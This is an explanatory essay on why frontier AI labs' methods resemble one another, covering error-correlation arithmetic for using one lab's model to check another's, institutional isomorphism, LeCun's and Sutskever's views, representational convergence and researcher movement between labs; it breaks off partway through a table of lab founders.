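# Why frontier AI labs converge on the same methods, and whether separate teams can stay independent

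## Frontier labs, their methods and what independence means

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In December 2026 the group is small. Its American members are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceXAI (Grok), which began as xAI. The Chinese companies Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu (GLM) are some way behind by most measures.

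These companies are rivals, but they hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers, aim to do well on the same tests and use similar chips, and their methods have much in common. People often count them as separate attempts at the same problem, expecting that if one lab's approach has a hidden flaw, another's may not. People also use them as checks on one another, for instance when a customer has one company's model review the work of another's. Both uses assume that the labs don't all share the same flaws, so how much protection each additional lab adds depends on how similar the labs are and why.

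Which lab leads depends on the ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, combines nine tests into one index. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on that index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57, followed by Google's best model with 50. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the best models whose trained parameters anyone could already download scored 32. In November, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' page on the model. The order is quite different on Arena, a site where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google held the first three places there in the week of 16–22 November, Meta was fourth, and Anthropic's best model was seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks, although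 Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rated it poor at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

Similar scores don't show that labs use similar methods, because two labs can reach the same score by different routes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, describes the leading models as "nearly indistinguishable from one another", but it is describing what the models can do. In the October index, GPT-6.1 Sol finished three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task, so something behind their scores was very different. Opus 5.5's own score ranged from 35 to 58, depending on its effort setting. To see whether labs are converging, in the sense that their methods are growing more similar, one has to look separately at each part of how a model is made.

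### How a lab makes a model

A lab starts by gathering text, computer code, images and other material. It throws out duplicates and junk, and decides how much code, how much mathematics, how many languages and how much text written by other models to include. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A model's architecture is the layout of the calculation that leads from input tokens to an output. Frontier models are neural networks, which are stacks of layers with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. Nearly all of them are variants of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central operation, attention, computes how much each position in a text should draw on information from other positions. Labs vary the design in many ways, for example by running only part of the network for each token.

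Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *q* to the token that did come next, its penalty is −log₂ *q*, which is one bit for a probability of a half and two bits for a quarter. The training software works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the average penalty, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model is very good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant.

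Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Typically, a lab first trains the model on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. The choice of tasks and graders shapes what the model is good at and how it behaves.

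Labs test the model throughout development and again at the end, on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that allow comparison with other models) and for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. They use the results to revise the data, the architecture and the graders, so a popular benchmark can influence every earlier step.

Two labs can be nearly identical at one of these steps and very different at another. Both may pretrain a transformer to predict the next token, while one includes a lot of code in its data and grades by automatic checks and the other relies on human raters. Differences in how labs test for danger are on record. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies, gave three of them a C+ for risk assessment and four an F. Grades for safety frameworks, the written commitments on how a company will handle dangerous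 capabilities, ranged from B− to F. Two companies with the same C+ may test in quite different ways, and an F may partly reflect what a company doesn't disclose. Still, a gap between B− and F makes it unlikely that the labs all do the same thing.

How similar the labs look also depends on which steps outsiders can see. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its architecture, but not the data mix or the graders used to train it. The leading companies mostly don't publish weights, and Stanford HAI found that frontier labs are disclosing less. Claims about what "all the labs" do are therefore best supported for architecture and the pretraining objective, and much less well supported for data and post-training.

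### Two senses of independence

"Independent" can mean two things when applied to labs. Two teams are causally independent if neither team's choices affect the other's and no common influence affects both. Two systems are statistically independent if knowing whether one fails on a given case doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it.

Whether teams influence each other does not determine whether their systems fail on the same cases. Two teams that have never communicated and share no teachers, papers or data may still build systems that fail together, because some cases are hard for everyone, just as pupils in different countries fall for the same trick question without copying. If a team instead studies a rival's model, finds its weak spots and trains its own model on them, the rival has influenced that team, yet the two models will share fewer failures than if the team had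 never looked.

Causal independence matters when the labs' choices serve as evidence. Suppose five labs use the same architecture. Their choices amount to something like five experimental results in its favour if each lab tried the alternatives for itself, but closer to one if four of them copied the first. Statistical independence matters once the systems are in use, when the practical worry is that all of them will fail at once, a risk that can be quantified.

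Take two systems that each fail with probability *p* on a randomly chosen case. Score a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Each system's score then has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The error correlation ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two scores, that is, the probability that both fail, minus *p*², divided by *p*(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.09ρ. Both systems fail on 1% of cases when ρ = 0, and on 6.4% (0.01 + 0.054 = 0.064) when ρ = 0.6.

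| Error correlation ρ | Both fail | Second fails, given that the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

So someone who adds a second, statistically independent system cuts the rate of total failure tenfold, from 10% to 1%. At a correlation of 0.6 the same purchase cuts it by about a third. (The 0.6 is there for the arithmetic; what real pairs of models show is a matter for measurement.)

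Correlation between systems reduces the benefit of a backup more when failures are rare. If two systems each fail on 1% of cases, both fail on 0.01% of cases when their failures are independent, but on about 0.6%, sixty times as many, when their failures have a correlation of 0.6. This is a problem because people most want a backup for rare, serious failures.

Adding more labs may not help much either. The formula covers only pairs, so larger groups require a further assumption about how failures cluster. The simplest assumption that agrees with the formula is that all the systems fail or succeed together on a fraction ρ of cases, and independently on the rest. Then *n* systems all fail with probability ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, going from two systems to five lowers the probability of total failure only from 6.4% to 6.0%, whereas five independent systems would all fail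 in one case in 100,000. Real failures may not cluster this neatly, and the 6.0% is not a forecast, but as long as all the systems share some failures, adding more systems cannot lower the probability of total failure below the probability of a shared failure.

The formula also assumes that all systems fail at the same rate. Real failure rates differ, which changes the expression slightly and keeps the correlation from quite reaching 1. ρ also counts failures on the same case whether or not the wrong answers match. That is appropriate when only one system needs to succeed. But when someone checks one model's answer against another's, two different wrong answers are much less dangerous than two identical ones, because the disagreement reveals a problem.

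### Institutional isomorphism

Long before anyone asked about AI labs, sociologists were studying why organisations in the same line of business often grow alike. In their classic paper *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in an established field become more similar even as the people who run them try to change them. They called the process institutional isomorphism. The "iron cage" is Max Weber's image for the constraints of rationalism and bureaucracy.

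The older explanation for why organisations look alike was that competition removes the inefficient forms and leaves similar survivors. DiMaggio and Powell argued, in a passage quoted in the course slides *(New) institutional analysis*, that organisations also compete for "political power and institutional legitimacy". They described three pressures that can make organisations alike whether or not the result is more efficient. One of their cases was WNET, a public television station in New York. According to Harrison (2024) in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, the station had lost government money and needed to placate critics in Washington. It brought in consultants, who recommended replacing its many small autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to resemble other broadcasters.

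Coercive pressure on an organisation comes from other organisations it depends on and from the expectations of society. In AI, the clearest example is a law that binds every lab. The European Union's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it and publish a summary of its training data. The pressure can also be less formal. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models over their cyber capabilities. In these examples, the governments put pressure on testing, paperwork and release, but did not tell labs which architecture to use.

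Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others that seem successful, because copying is the safe course when nobody understands a technology well or goals are vague. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and by the end of February 2025 Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all had reasoning models. This is only partly an example of mimetic pressure, since o1's published scores gave rivals good reason to follow. A clearer example would be a lab that keeps a rival's published training settings because testing the alternatives at full scale would cost too much.

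Normative pressure comes from the professions. People with the same training share ideas about how to do the job properly, and employers then select for people who hold those ideas. Many AI researchers attend similar doctoral programmes and publish at the same few conferences, where reviewers teach them what counts as a sound experiment.

The theory applies less clearly to AI labs than these examples suggest. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (Powell, 2023), a lecture that looks back on the paper, summarises the argument and begins with a condition. Where competition is fierce and selection on performance is intense, organisations in the same niche will become similar for that reason alone, and the three pressures matter only where these conditions don't hold. Frontier labs compete fiercely, and benchmarks make some kinds of performance very visible. On Powell's terms, the three pressures therefore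 aren't needed to explain similarities in whatever benchmarks reward. The theory has more scope to explain choices whose success is hard to measure, such as how to test for rare dangers or what character to give a model.

The pressures may also reach organisations through the models they use. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that because organisations increasingly draw on the same few models, isomorphism may now act on wording that was already similar when the models produced it. This conjecture concerns the users of AI more than its makers, but it is relevant to the practice of using one lab's model to check another's. A company and its auditor could buy models from different labs and still start from much the same text.

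Critics have mostly complained about what the theory leaves out. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, called the focus on isomorphism one-sided because it overlooks how institutions grow apart. Powell concedes much of this. If he were reviewing the paper today, he would ask, among other things, whether similar mechanisms also produce difference, and what happens when the three pressures conflict, as when groups of professionals clash. The safety grades raise the same problem for applying the theory to AI. The nine companies work in one field and draw on much the same profession, but the grades for their safety frameworks still range from B− to F.

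## Three explanations of why the labs resemble each other

DiMaggio and Powell looked to organisations' surroundings to explain why they become alike. Some people who know the AI labs well also look there, and think the labs are alike because they share staff, tests and investors. Others think the surroundings matter little, because there are only a few good ways to build a capable model and any team that searches well will find them. Still others think the labs are less alike than they look, or will soon diverge.

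To see how these explanations differ, suppose one lab had cut itself off in 2020, with plenty of money and chips but no new staff, outside papers or access to rivals' models. If the labs resemble each other because of their surroundings, that lab would now be building its models quite differently from the others. If they resemble each other because of the problem they are solving, it would have ended up with much the same methods. If the labs are already drifting apart out of public view, the isolated lab wouldn't stand out much, because every lab is partly isolated. Nobody can run this experiment, so people argue from indirect evidence. Different explanations may also be right for different steps in making a model.

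### The surroundings make labs alike

Yann LeCun has argued this most loudly. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta for more than a decade before leaving in November 2025 to found a company that is trying a different method.

Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, used the herd image before LeCun did, describing Meta as "desperate to catch up with the herd" when news of his departure broke. In January 2026, LeCun called the industry "completely LLM-pilled" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind all the frontier labs build) and described Silicon Valley companies as "all digging the same trench" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He then told The New York Times of a "herd effect" in which "everyone in Silicon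 Valley has to work on the same thing", which leaves little room for approaches that may be more promising in the long term. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) dates the interview to 26 January, and DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’* reprints it.

LeCun gave reasons later in the year at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* paraphrases him as saying that no lab can risk deviating because every lab is poaching the same engineers and chasing the same benchmarks, which produces a monoculture. His direct quotations are more about belief than about hiring. He says people who expect bigger LLMs to lead to superintelligence "took the pill, and now they're hypnotized".

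Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The labs recruit from one small pool of engineers, who bring similar ideas and habits wherever they go.
2. Customers, investors and recruits judge all the labs by the same benchmarks.
3. A lab that switched to an unproven method would do worse on those benchmarks for a while, and would lose money and staff before the method could pay off.
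4. So each lab stays with the common method, even if some of its own researchers suspect there is a better one.

The claim that no lab can risk deviating depends on how much a lab would lose by switching methods, which LeCun doesn't spell out. Suppose a lab thinks an unproven method has probability *s* of working, would be worth *V* if it did, and would set the lab back by *c* in the meantime. Switching is worthwhile only if *sV* > *c*. Poaching and benchmarks raise *c*. Fast imitation lowers *V*, because a lab that succeeds doesn't keep the method to itself for long.

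Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described this imitation to Patel in a November 2025 podcast interview, *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that when one company makes an advance, the others scramble to produce something similar, and competition pushes prices down. Trying something different can therefore be a bad bet for each lab, even when the whole field would gain if one of them did it.

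Sutskever's account of the past few years also fits LeCun's complaint. Around 2020, labs learnt that a larger network with more data and more compute reliably gave a better model. Companies loved this, Sutskever told Patel, because it was a "very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas money spent on open-ended research might bring nothing. The field ended up with "more companies than ideas", he said, because scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and everyone started doing the same thing.

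Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) gives some support to the premise about hiring. It describes companies paying repeatedly to recruit or retain "the same small circle of people". Meta looks like an example of the whole argument. LeCun's research there, on systems that predict the results of their own actions, had Mark Zuckerberg's backing, according to French Tech Journal. In 2025, when outside researchers criticised Meta's Llama 4 model, Zuckerberg set up a group to connect the research lab with the Llama team, and its short-term goals took over. Meta seems to have cut back on its alternative to the common method after falling behind on that method. But this is LeCun's version of why he left, and his new company stands to gain if people believe it.

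Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has less reason to criticize LLMs. Kahn reports that at Davos, Hassabis put the chance of human-level AI within the decade at 50%, but said it would not come from models built exactly like today's and might take "one or two more breakthroughs". Google is still developing Gemini. It may be following the other labs, or Hassabis may expect human-level AI to be built partly on LLMs.

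LeCun argues that the labs follow one another and that they are heading into a dead end. The critics whom The New York Times interviewed mostly disputed the second claim. Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tests models, replied that "progress is not slowing down". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, agreed with LeCun that LLMs aren't a path to true intelligence, but noted that they are increasingly useful for programming and that LeCun's alternatives are unproven.

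If LLMs are the best method available, labs would choose them without any herding, so the herd claim depends partly on how good LLMs are. The evidence has gone against LeCun's claim at VivaTech that LLMs disseminate knowledge rather than generate it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using a Claude model found a new, much better attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK and a new way to attack a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES.

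The Chinese labs are also a problem for LeCun's poaching explanation. They are far from Silicon Valley and hire largely from a different pool of people, yet they build LLMs too. Poaching can't explain much of that similarity. Papers and benchmarks might, because they cross borders more easily than employees do.

### The problem makes labs alike

Perhaps the labs all build LLMs because LLMs work. On this view, the labs have much the same goals, some designs meet those goals measurably better than others, and every lab has the money to try many designs. A team that tests carefully will therefore choose the same designs as its rivals, whoever its engineers are and wherever they used to work.

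Scientists have often made the same discovery separately, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus and Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), argued that such "multiples" are the normal case and that discoveries made only once need explaining. Of the 264 multiples he and Elinor Barber had studied, 179 involved two people or teams, 51 involved three, and a couple involved nine. Merton thought the true number of multiples was much higher, because scientists who see a rival publish first often drop the work and leave no trace of it.

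Coincidences like these can happen even when the problem has more than one answer. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this by imagining a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples. On average, about 368 apples go untouched, 368 are picked by one person, and 264 are picked by two or more. So even though every apple is equally likely to be picked, about 42% of those picked are picked by more than one person.

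If five labs each pick one of ten promising ideas at random, the chance that at least two pick the same one is about 70%. The chance that all five pick the same one is one in 10,000. So chance can easily explain why two labs arrive at the same technique in the same year, but not why nearly every lab uses a transformer. That must be because something about the problem strongly favors transformers or because the labs strongly influence each other.

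Merton's theory doesn't settle which explanation is right. In his account, a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge has built up in the culture and enough people are paying attention to the problem. But that knowledge is part of the researchers' shared surroundings. Darwin and Wallace didn't copy each other, but both had read Malthus. AI researchers have read far more of the same things, so two labs that make the same discovery without copying each other may still not be causally independent.

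A more ambitious version of the argument is about the models' internal workings. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and tends to give similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that as networks improve, their representations converge on one statistical picture of the world, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's idea that we see only shadows of a deeper reality.

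To measure this, Huh and colleagues gave about a thousand pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then listed each item's ten nearest neighbours according to each model. They scored the similarity of two models as the average share of neighbours their lists had in common. Better language models were more similar to vision models. The highest scores were around 0.16, well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance but far below 1, the score for identical neighbourhoods.

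Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best one. And networks tend to find simple solutions, of which there are fewer than complicated ones. They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Take a network trained to give high scores to pairs of observations that occur together and low scores to random pairs. Its best possible score for observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

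log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))],

which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If pictures and words both recorded the same events without losing anything, these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the ideal representations. Real captions lose a great deal, which is one reason to expect the convergence to stop short.

Recent replies have weakened the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), showed that some common measures of similarity rise simply because networks get bigger. When they corrected for this, most of the convergence in the overall shape of representations disappeared, though models still agreed to a significant degree on which items are neighbours. Koepke and colleagues, in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), found that even this agreement drops a lot when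 the search covers millions of items instead of a thousand. The models mostly still group items by the same broad subjects, but arrange them differently within each subject. They also found that newer language models no longer follow the upward trend.

Even the strong form of the hypothesis implies only that different methods lead to similar models, not that labs must use the same methods. If so, a lab could choose different data and training methods and still end up with a model much like everyone else's. Huh and colleagues also allowed that part of the convergence may come from researchers' shared preferences and from chips that suit some designs better than others, which are the kinds of causes LeCun has in mind.

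Some people in the industry explain the close race between labs by comparing it to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister was the first to run a mile in under four minutes, in May 1954, and within two years five more runners had done it. They argue that once one lab shows something is possible, others with similar ideas, money and computers soon do it too. The usual example is the quick spread of reasoning models after OpenAI's o1.

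The running story is less simple than the moral people draw from it, because two of the men who quickly followed Bannister had different connections to him. John Landy, who broke Bannister's record 46 days later, had worked in parallel and had already run within about two seconds of four minutes in 1952, before anyone proved it could be done. Chris Chataway, who got under four minutes in 1955, had been one of Bannister's pacemakers and had seen exactly how it was done. You couldn't tell from the dates alone which of them had been on Bannister's team.

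Sutskever told Patel that when a company releases something new, it won't be clear to others how it works, "but it will be clear that something different is possible, and that is information". A rival who acts on that information is no longer causally independent of that company, but still has to find a method and may find a different one.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement describing an apparent case of simultaneous discovery. They wrote that researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so separate teams ought to find the same ones. The discovery is also good evidence that the two labs' models have reached a similar level of ability in this area.

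It is much weaker evidence about methods. The companies name no algorithms, so they may not have found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding how they found them and exactly when. They also don't say whether "separately" means that neither knew anything of the other's work or only that they didn't work together. Anthropic had published its attacks on HAWK and AES on 28 July, so from then on anyone at OpenAI could know that models were capable of this kind of discovery. If OpenAI's researchers made their discoveries afterwards, knowing it was possible could have helped them. Both companies also test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so both were already looking at cryptography.

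Full disclosure of the weaknesses also wouldn't reveal much about how the labs built the models that found them, because two models could have found the same flaw whether they were nearly identical or very different. Anyone who had a view before 5 December on whether the labs were converging has little reason to change it.

### The labs are drifting apart

Patel asked Sutskever why models from different companies are so alike, even when the companies may have used different data. Sutskever suspected that the data overlap more than they seem to. He said that pretrained models are "pretty much the same" because labs train them on the same data, and that "some differentiation starts to emerge" in reinforcement learning and other post-training.

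Sutskever had explained earlier in the interview that a lab wants all the data it can get for pretraining, so it doesn't have to think hard about what to include. In reinforcement learning, it has to decide which tasks the model will practise and how to grade them, and there are "so many degrees of freedom" that two teams are unlikely to make the same choices. He had also gathered from Twitter posts that labs now spend more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. If that is right, labs are putting more of their compute into the stage where they differ, and their models should be getting less alike.

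Sutskever made clear that much of this is hearsay. He overstates how little choice labs have in pretraining, since they do decide how much code or mathematics to include. He also said that researchers want good scores on release day, so they "take inspiration from the evals" (the benchmarks) when they design practice tasks. If every lab does this with the same benchmarks, reinforcement learning could make the labs more alike again.

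LeCun thinks competition keeps labs on the same track, but it might also push them apart. Sutskever, talking about more advanced future systems, expected companies to settle in different niches. One company would use a huge amount of compute to become very good at litigation, for example, and a rival wouldn't think it worth starting from scratch to catch up. Both could be right in different markets, because a lab does well to match the leader if all the customers want the single best model, but does better by offering something different if their needs vary. Even then, a company can specialise without changing its basic method.

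Secrecy is another reason to expect labs to drift apart. They used to build on the same published results, but if each now keeps its findings to itself, the differences in what they know add up. Suppose a lab makes one useful discovery a month and tells nobody. After two years, its researchers are working from two dozen results that no rival has, and experiments that make sense to them may make no sense to researchers at other labs.

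Labs do seem to be sharing less. Stanford HAI found that they disclose less, and DT Next reports that several companies, including Meta, appear to be moving away from open research because they want a competitive advantage and worry about dangerous uses. When Patel asked Sutskever how models might learn as efficiently as people do, he said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

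LeCun calls the retreat from openness a "disaster" because a field moves faster when everyone shares. This is in slight tension with the complaint about herds, since sharing also spreads methods to everyone. LeCun could answer that openness lets people outside the big companies try things the companies won't. That is true, but many of those people start from the same open-weight models.

Secrecy guarantees drift between labs only if their methods stay secret. Engineers may take them to their next job, and rivals may discover them on their own, as Merton would expect. Secrecy also makes drift hard to check, because an outsider who can't see the labs' methods can't tell whether they are diverging or whether five teams are keeping the same discovery from one another.

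Sutskever thinks the current approach will "go some distance and then peter out", and that once someone finds a better one, the companies will probably converge on it eventually. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, in which people tried many things, and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, in which they mostly did one thing. If the field works this way, labs try different methods until somebody finds one that works and then converge on it, so how alike they look depends on when one looks.

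### Where the explanations part

The disagreement comes down to a handful of questions that evidence could settle, at least in part.

One test is whether people carry methods with them. If LeCun is right about poaching, a lab that hires a rival's engineers should become more like that rival than a lab that doesn't. If the problem determines the method, new staff may speed a lab up but shouldn't change which methods it ends up using. The comparison is difficult because labs often hire people for projects they have already decided on, so when a lab changes its methods soon after a hire, the planned change may have been the reason for the hire.

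How fast ideas leak matters to all sides, but speed alone doesn't show whether a lab learnt from a rival. A lab that matches a rival's advance within three months may have learnt how it works, or may already have been three months behind on the same path. Shared arbitrary choices are better evidence. Scholars can tell that one manuscript is a copy of another when both contain the same mistakes, because two scribes would hardly make them independently. Similarly, two labs may each find a clearly beneficial choice by testing, but if they share many choices that have no effect on performance, they have probably learnt from each other or from a common source.

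The labs may also resemble each other because their shared benchmarks and chips favor one method. A design can win every comparison because it suits the particular tests and hardware the labs used, rather than because the problem has a single best answer. If another design would have won on different tests or chips, the labs are alike because of the tests and chips they share, even if each lab tested every alternative carefully and copied nobody.

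Labs' methods can diverge only if the labs keep important choices secret for long enough to build on them. Three months of secrecy hardly isolates a lab, but after three years it may be working in what is effectively a different field.

Anyone who relies on one lab's model to catch another's mistakes most needs to know whether the models fail together. Knowing this wouldn't by itself explain why the labs are alike, since models can share failures because of common methods, common data or simply hard cases. Still, if Sutskever is right, models from different labs should share many failures after pretraining and fewer after reinforcement learning. If the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis is right, models from all labs should represent the world more and more similarly as they improve, and their remaining mistakes may become more similar too.

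## Whether researchers who change employers carry methods with them

Hiring makes two labs more alike only if a researcher who moves between them knows something the new employer doesn't, and the new employer acts on it. Researchers certainly know a great deal that their labs don't publish. It is less clear how much of it they are allowed to take with them, and what it changes at the new lab.

### What a researcher takes along

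A researcher who leaves a lab has to leave its code, data and documents behind. Trade-secret law protects these, as well as specific secrets the researcher has memorised. The researcher may take general skill and experience. In AI, that includes a sense of which kinds of experiment tend to fail, habits for tuning a training run (which settings to adjust first, which odd-looking curves to ignore) and opinions about what to work on next.

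The line between a trade secret and a researcher's own expertise isn't sharp. A table of a hundred failed runs with their settings can be a trade secret, because a rival would save money by not repeating them. The intuition a researcher gains from watching those runs fail is much harder to claim as property, and a court can't make the researcher forget it.

Such hunches can save a lab several costly training runs. Suppose one of twenty ideas works, and each takes one run to test. A lab that tries them in random order needs 10.5 runs on average to find the good one. If a new recruit can correctly rule out fifteen, the average falls to three. But the recruit also brings the old lab's mistakes. If the recruit rules out the good idea because the old lab's test of it had a bug, both labs now ignore it.

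Much of what a researcher carries is tacit knowledge, which people haven't written down, often because they couldn't. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied several British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None got one to work from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had all been in touch with people who had already built one. Training a model is different because the instructions are written as a program, which anyone who has it can run. But the program doesn't usually show why its writers chose its settings or what they tried first.

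Economists and management scholars use the term "learning by hiring" for a company gaining knowledge by recruiting from another. Much of their evidence comes from patents, which name their inventors and cite earlier patents. If a company cites an engineer's earlier patents more often after hiring the engineer, the engineer probably brought some knowledge to the company. In a 1999 study of semiconductor patents, Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut found that engineers who changed employers spread knowledge within a region, especially in Silicon Valley.

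In 2003, Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu studied semiconductor engineers who had left American companies for foreign ones. The new employers learnt more when the engineer's expertise was far from their own, when the engineer worked outside their core technology, and when the employers were less tied to their established ways of working. These findings count against the idea that poaching makes frontier labs alike. When one lab hires another's pretraining specialist, the specialist's expertise is close to what the lab already has, and pretraining is at the core of what it does. If AI is like semiconductors in this respect, such hires should change a lab's methods less than hires with more distant expertise.

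Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, studied AI workers in particular, using more than 460 million job records to trace moves among about 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. They found that companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from companies that had invested in AI. The gains were two to three times as large as those from hiring other IT workers. But nearly all of the benefit came from recruits whose previous employers had few layers of management and ran many quick experiments.

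So AI workers seem to carry something valuable between employers, and its value depends on where they learnt it. That doesn't necessarily make the two employers' methods alike. Wang and colleagues think flat, experimental companies produce versatile generalists. A generalist may raise productivity by applying the old employer's methods or by working out others that suit the new employer.

### How many people move

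Frontier labs often hire from one another. Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the movement of technical staff, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 60% went to three rivals: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

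DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. These ratios reflect growth as much as loyalty, since a fast-growing company will have many arrivals for each departure even if people leave at an ordinary rate.

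Staff growth may affect a lab's methods more than departures do. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022. At that rate, a lab with 100 people in January has 252 in December, and at least 60% of them joined during the year. Most of these new hires must have formed their working habits somewhere else. It is unclear whether they bring those habits into the lab or adopt the lab's own, and the answer probably depends on how many come from the same place. A few dozen people from one DeepMind team could bring a shared way of working with them, which the same number from thirty universities could not.

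Only 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind specialised in large language models or in multimodal systems, which also handle images or sound. The others may know nothing useful to a rival about how Google pretrains Gemini.

The best-known moves of 2026 differ in what the researchers could bring to their new employers. In June, Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer and co-led the Gemini project, left Google for OpenAI. Within a day, John Jumper left for Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. Shazeer could tell OpenAI a lot about how a rival builds its main model, while the AlphaFold researchers are more likely to have brought Anthropic expertise that it lacked.

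The largest study of such moves covers far more than the frontier labs. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records from 58 countries to identify moves between listed companies within the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They counted a move as an AI move if the job the person left matched a list of 213 AI-related terms.

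AI hiring became more concentrated. The top tenth of recruiters hired 55.8% of AI workers in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022, while the equivalent share for other jobs stayed higher, near 83%. Past success in hiring also helped companies slightly more in AI than in other jobs. By the American estimates, a company with twice as many past AI hires as another attracts about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for other workers.

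But the companies at the centre of the network kept changing. Li and colleagues ranked companies with PageRank, a formula devised for web pages. In their version, a company scores highly if it hires from other high-scoring companies. On average, 72.6% of the American companies in the top tenth were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other jobs. After adjusting for a company's workforce and assets, a rise of one standard deviation in its score was associated with a market value about 2.3% higher the following year.

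The study measures worker flows and company value, but not whether methods grew more similar. A company might gain value because its recruits brought useful knowledge, or because its good prospects attracted both recruits and investors, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't publicly listed, but Walmart and General Motors are among its ten most central American companies. The data end in 2022, just as ChatGPT was starting the current AI race. The study is good evidence that AI workers move around a lot and that investors may care where they go, but it can't show whether Claude resembles GPT because of those moves.

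### Where the labs' founders came from

The founders of several frontier labs once worked together. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) map about 60 prominent people and 40 organisations, and argue that nearly every important frontier model has roots in OpenAI. OpenAI drew many of its researchers from Google Brain, the research group where some of the transformer's inventors worked.

| Lab | Began | Some founders and where they had worked |
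|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2020–21 | Dario Amodei and Chris Olah (Google, then OpenAI); Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown (OpenAI) |
| xAI | 2023 | Igor Babuschkin (DeepMind and OpenAI); Kyle Kosic (OpenAI) |
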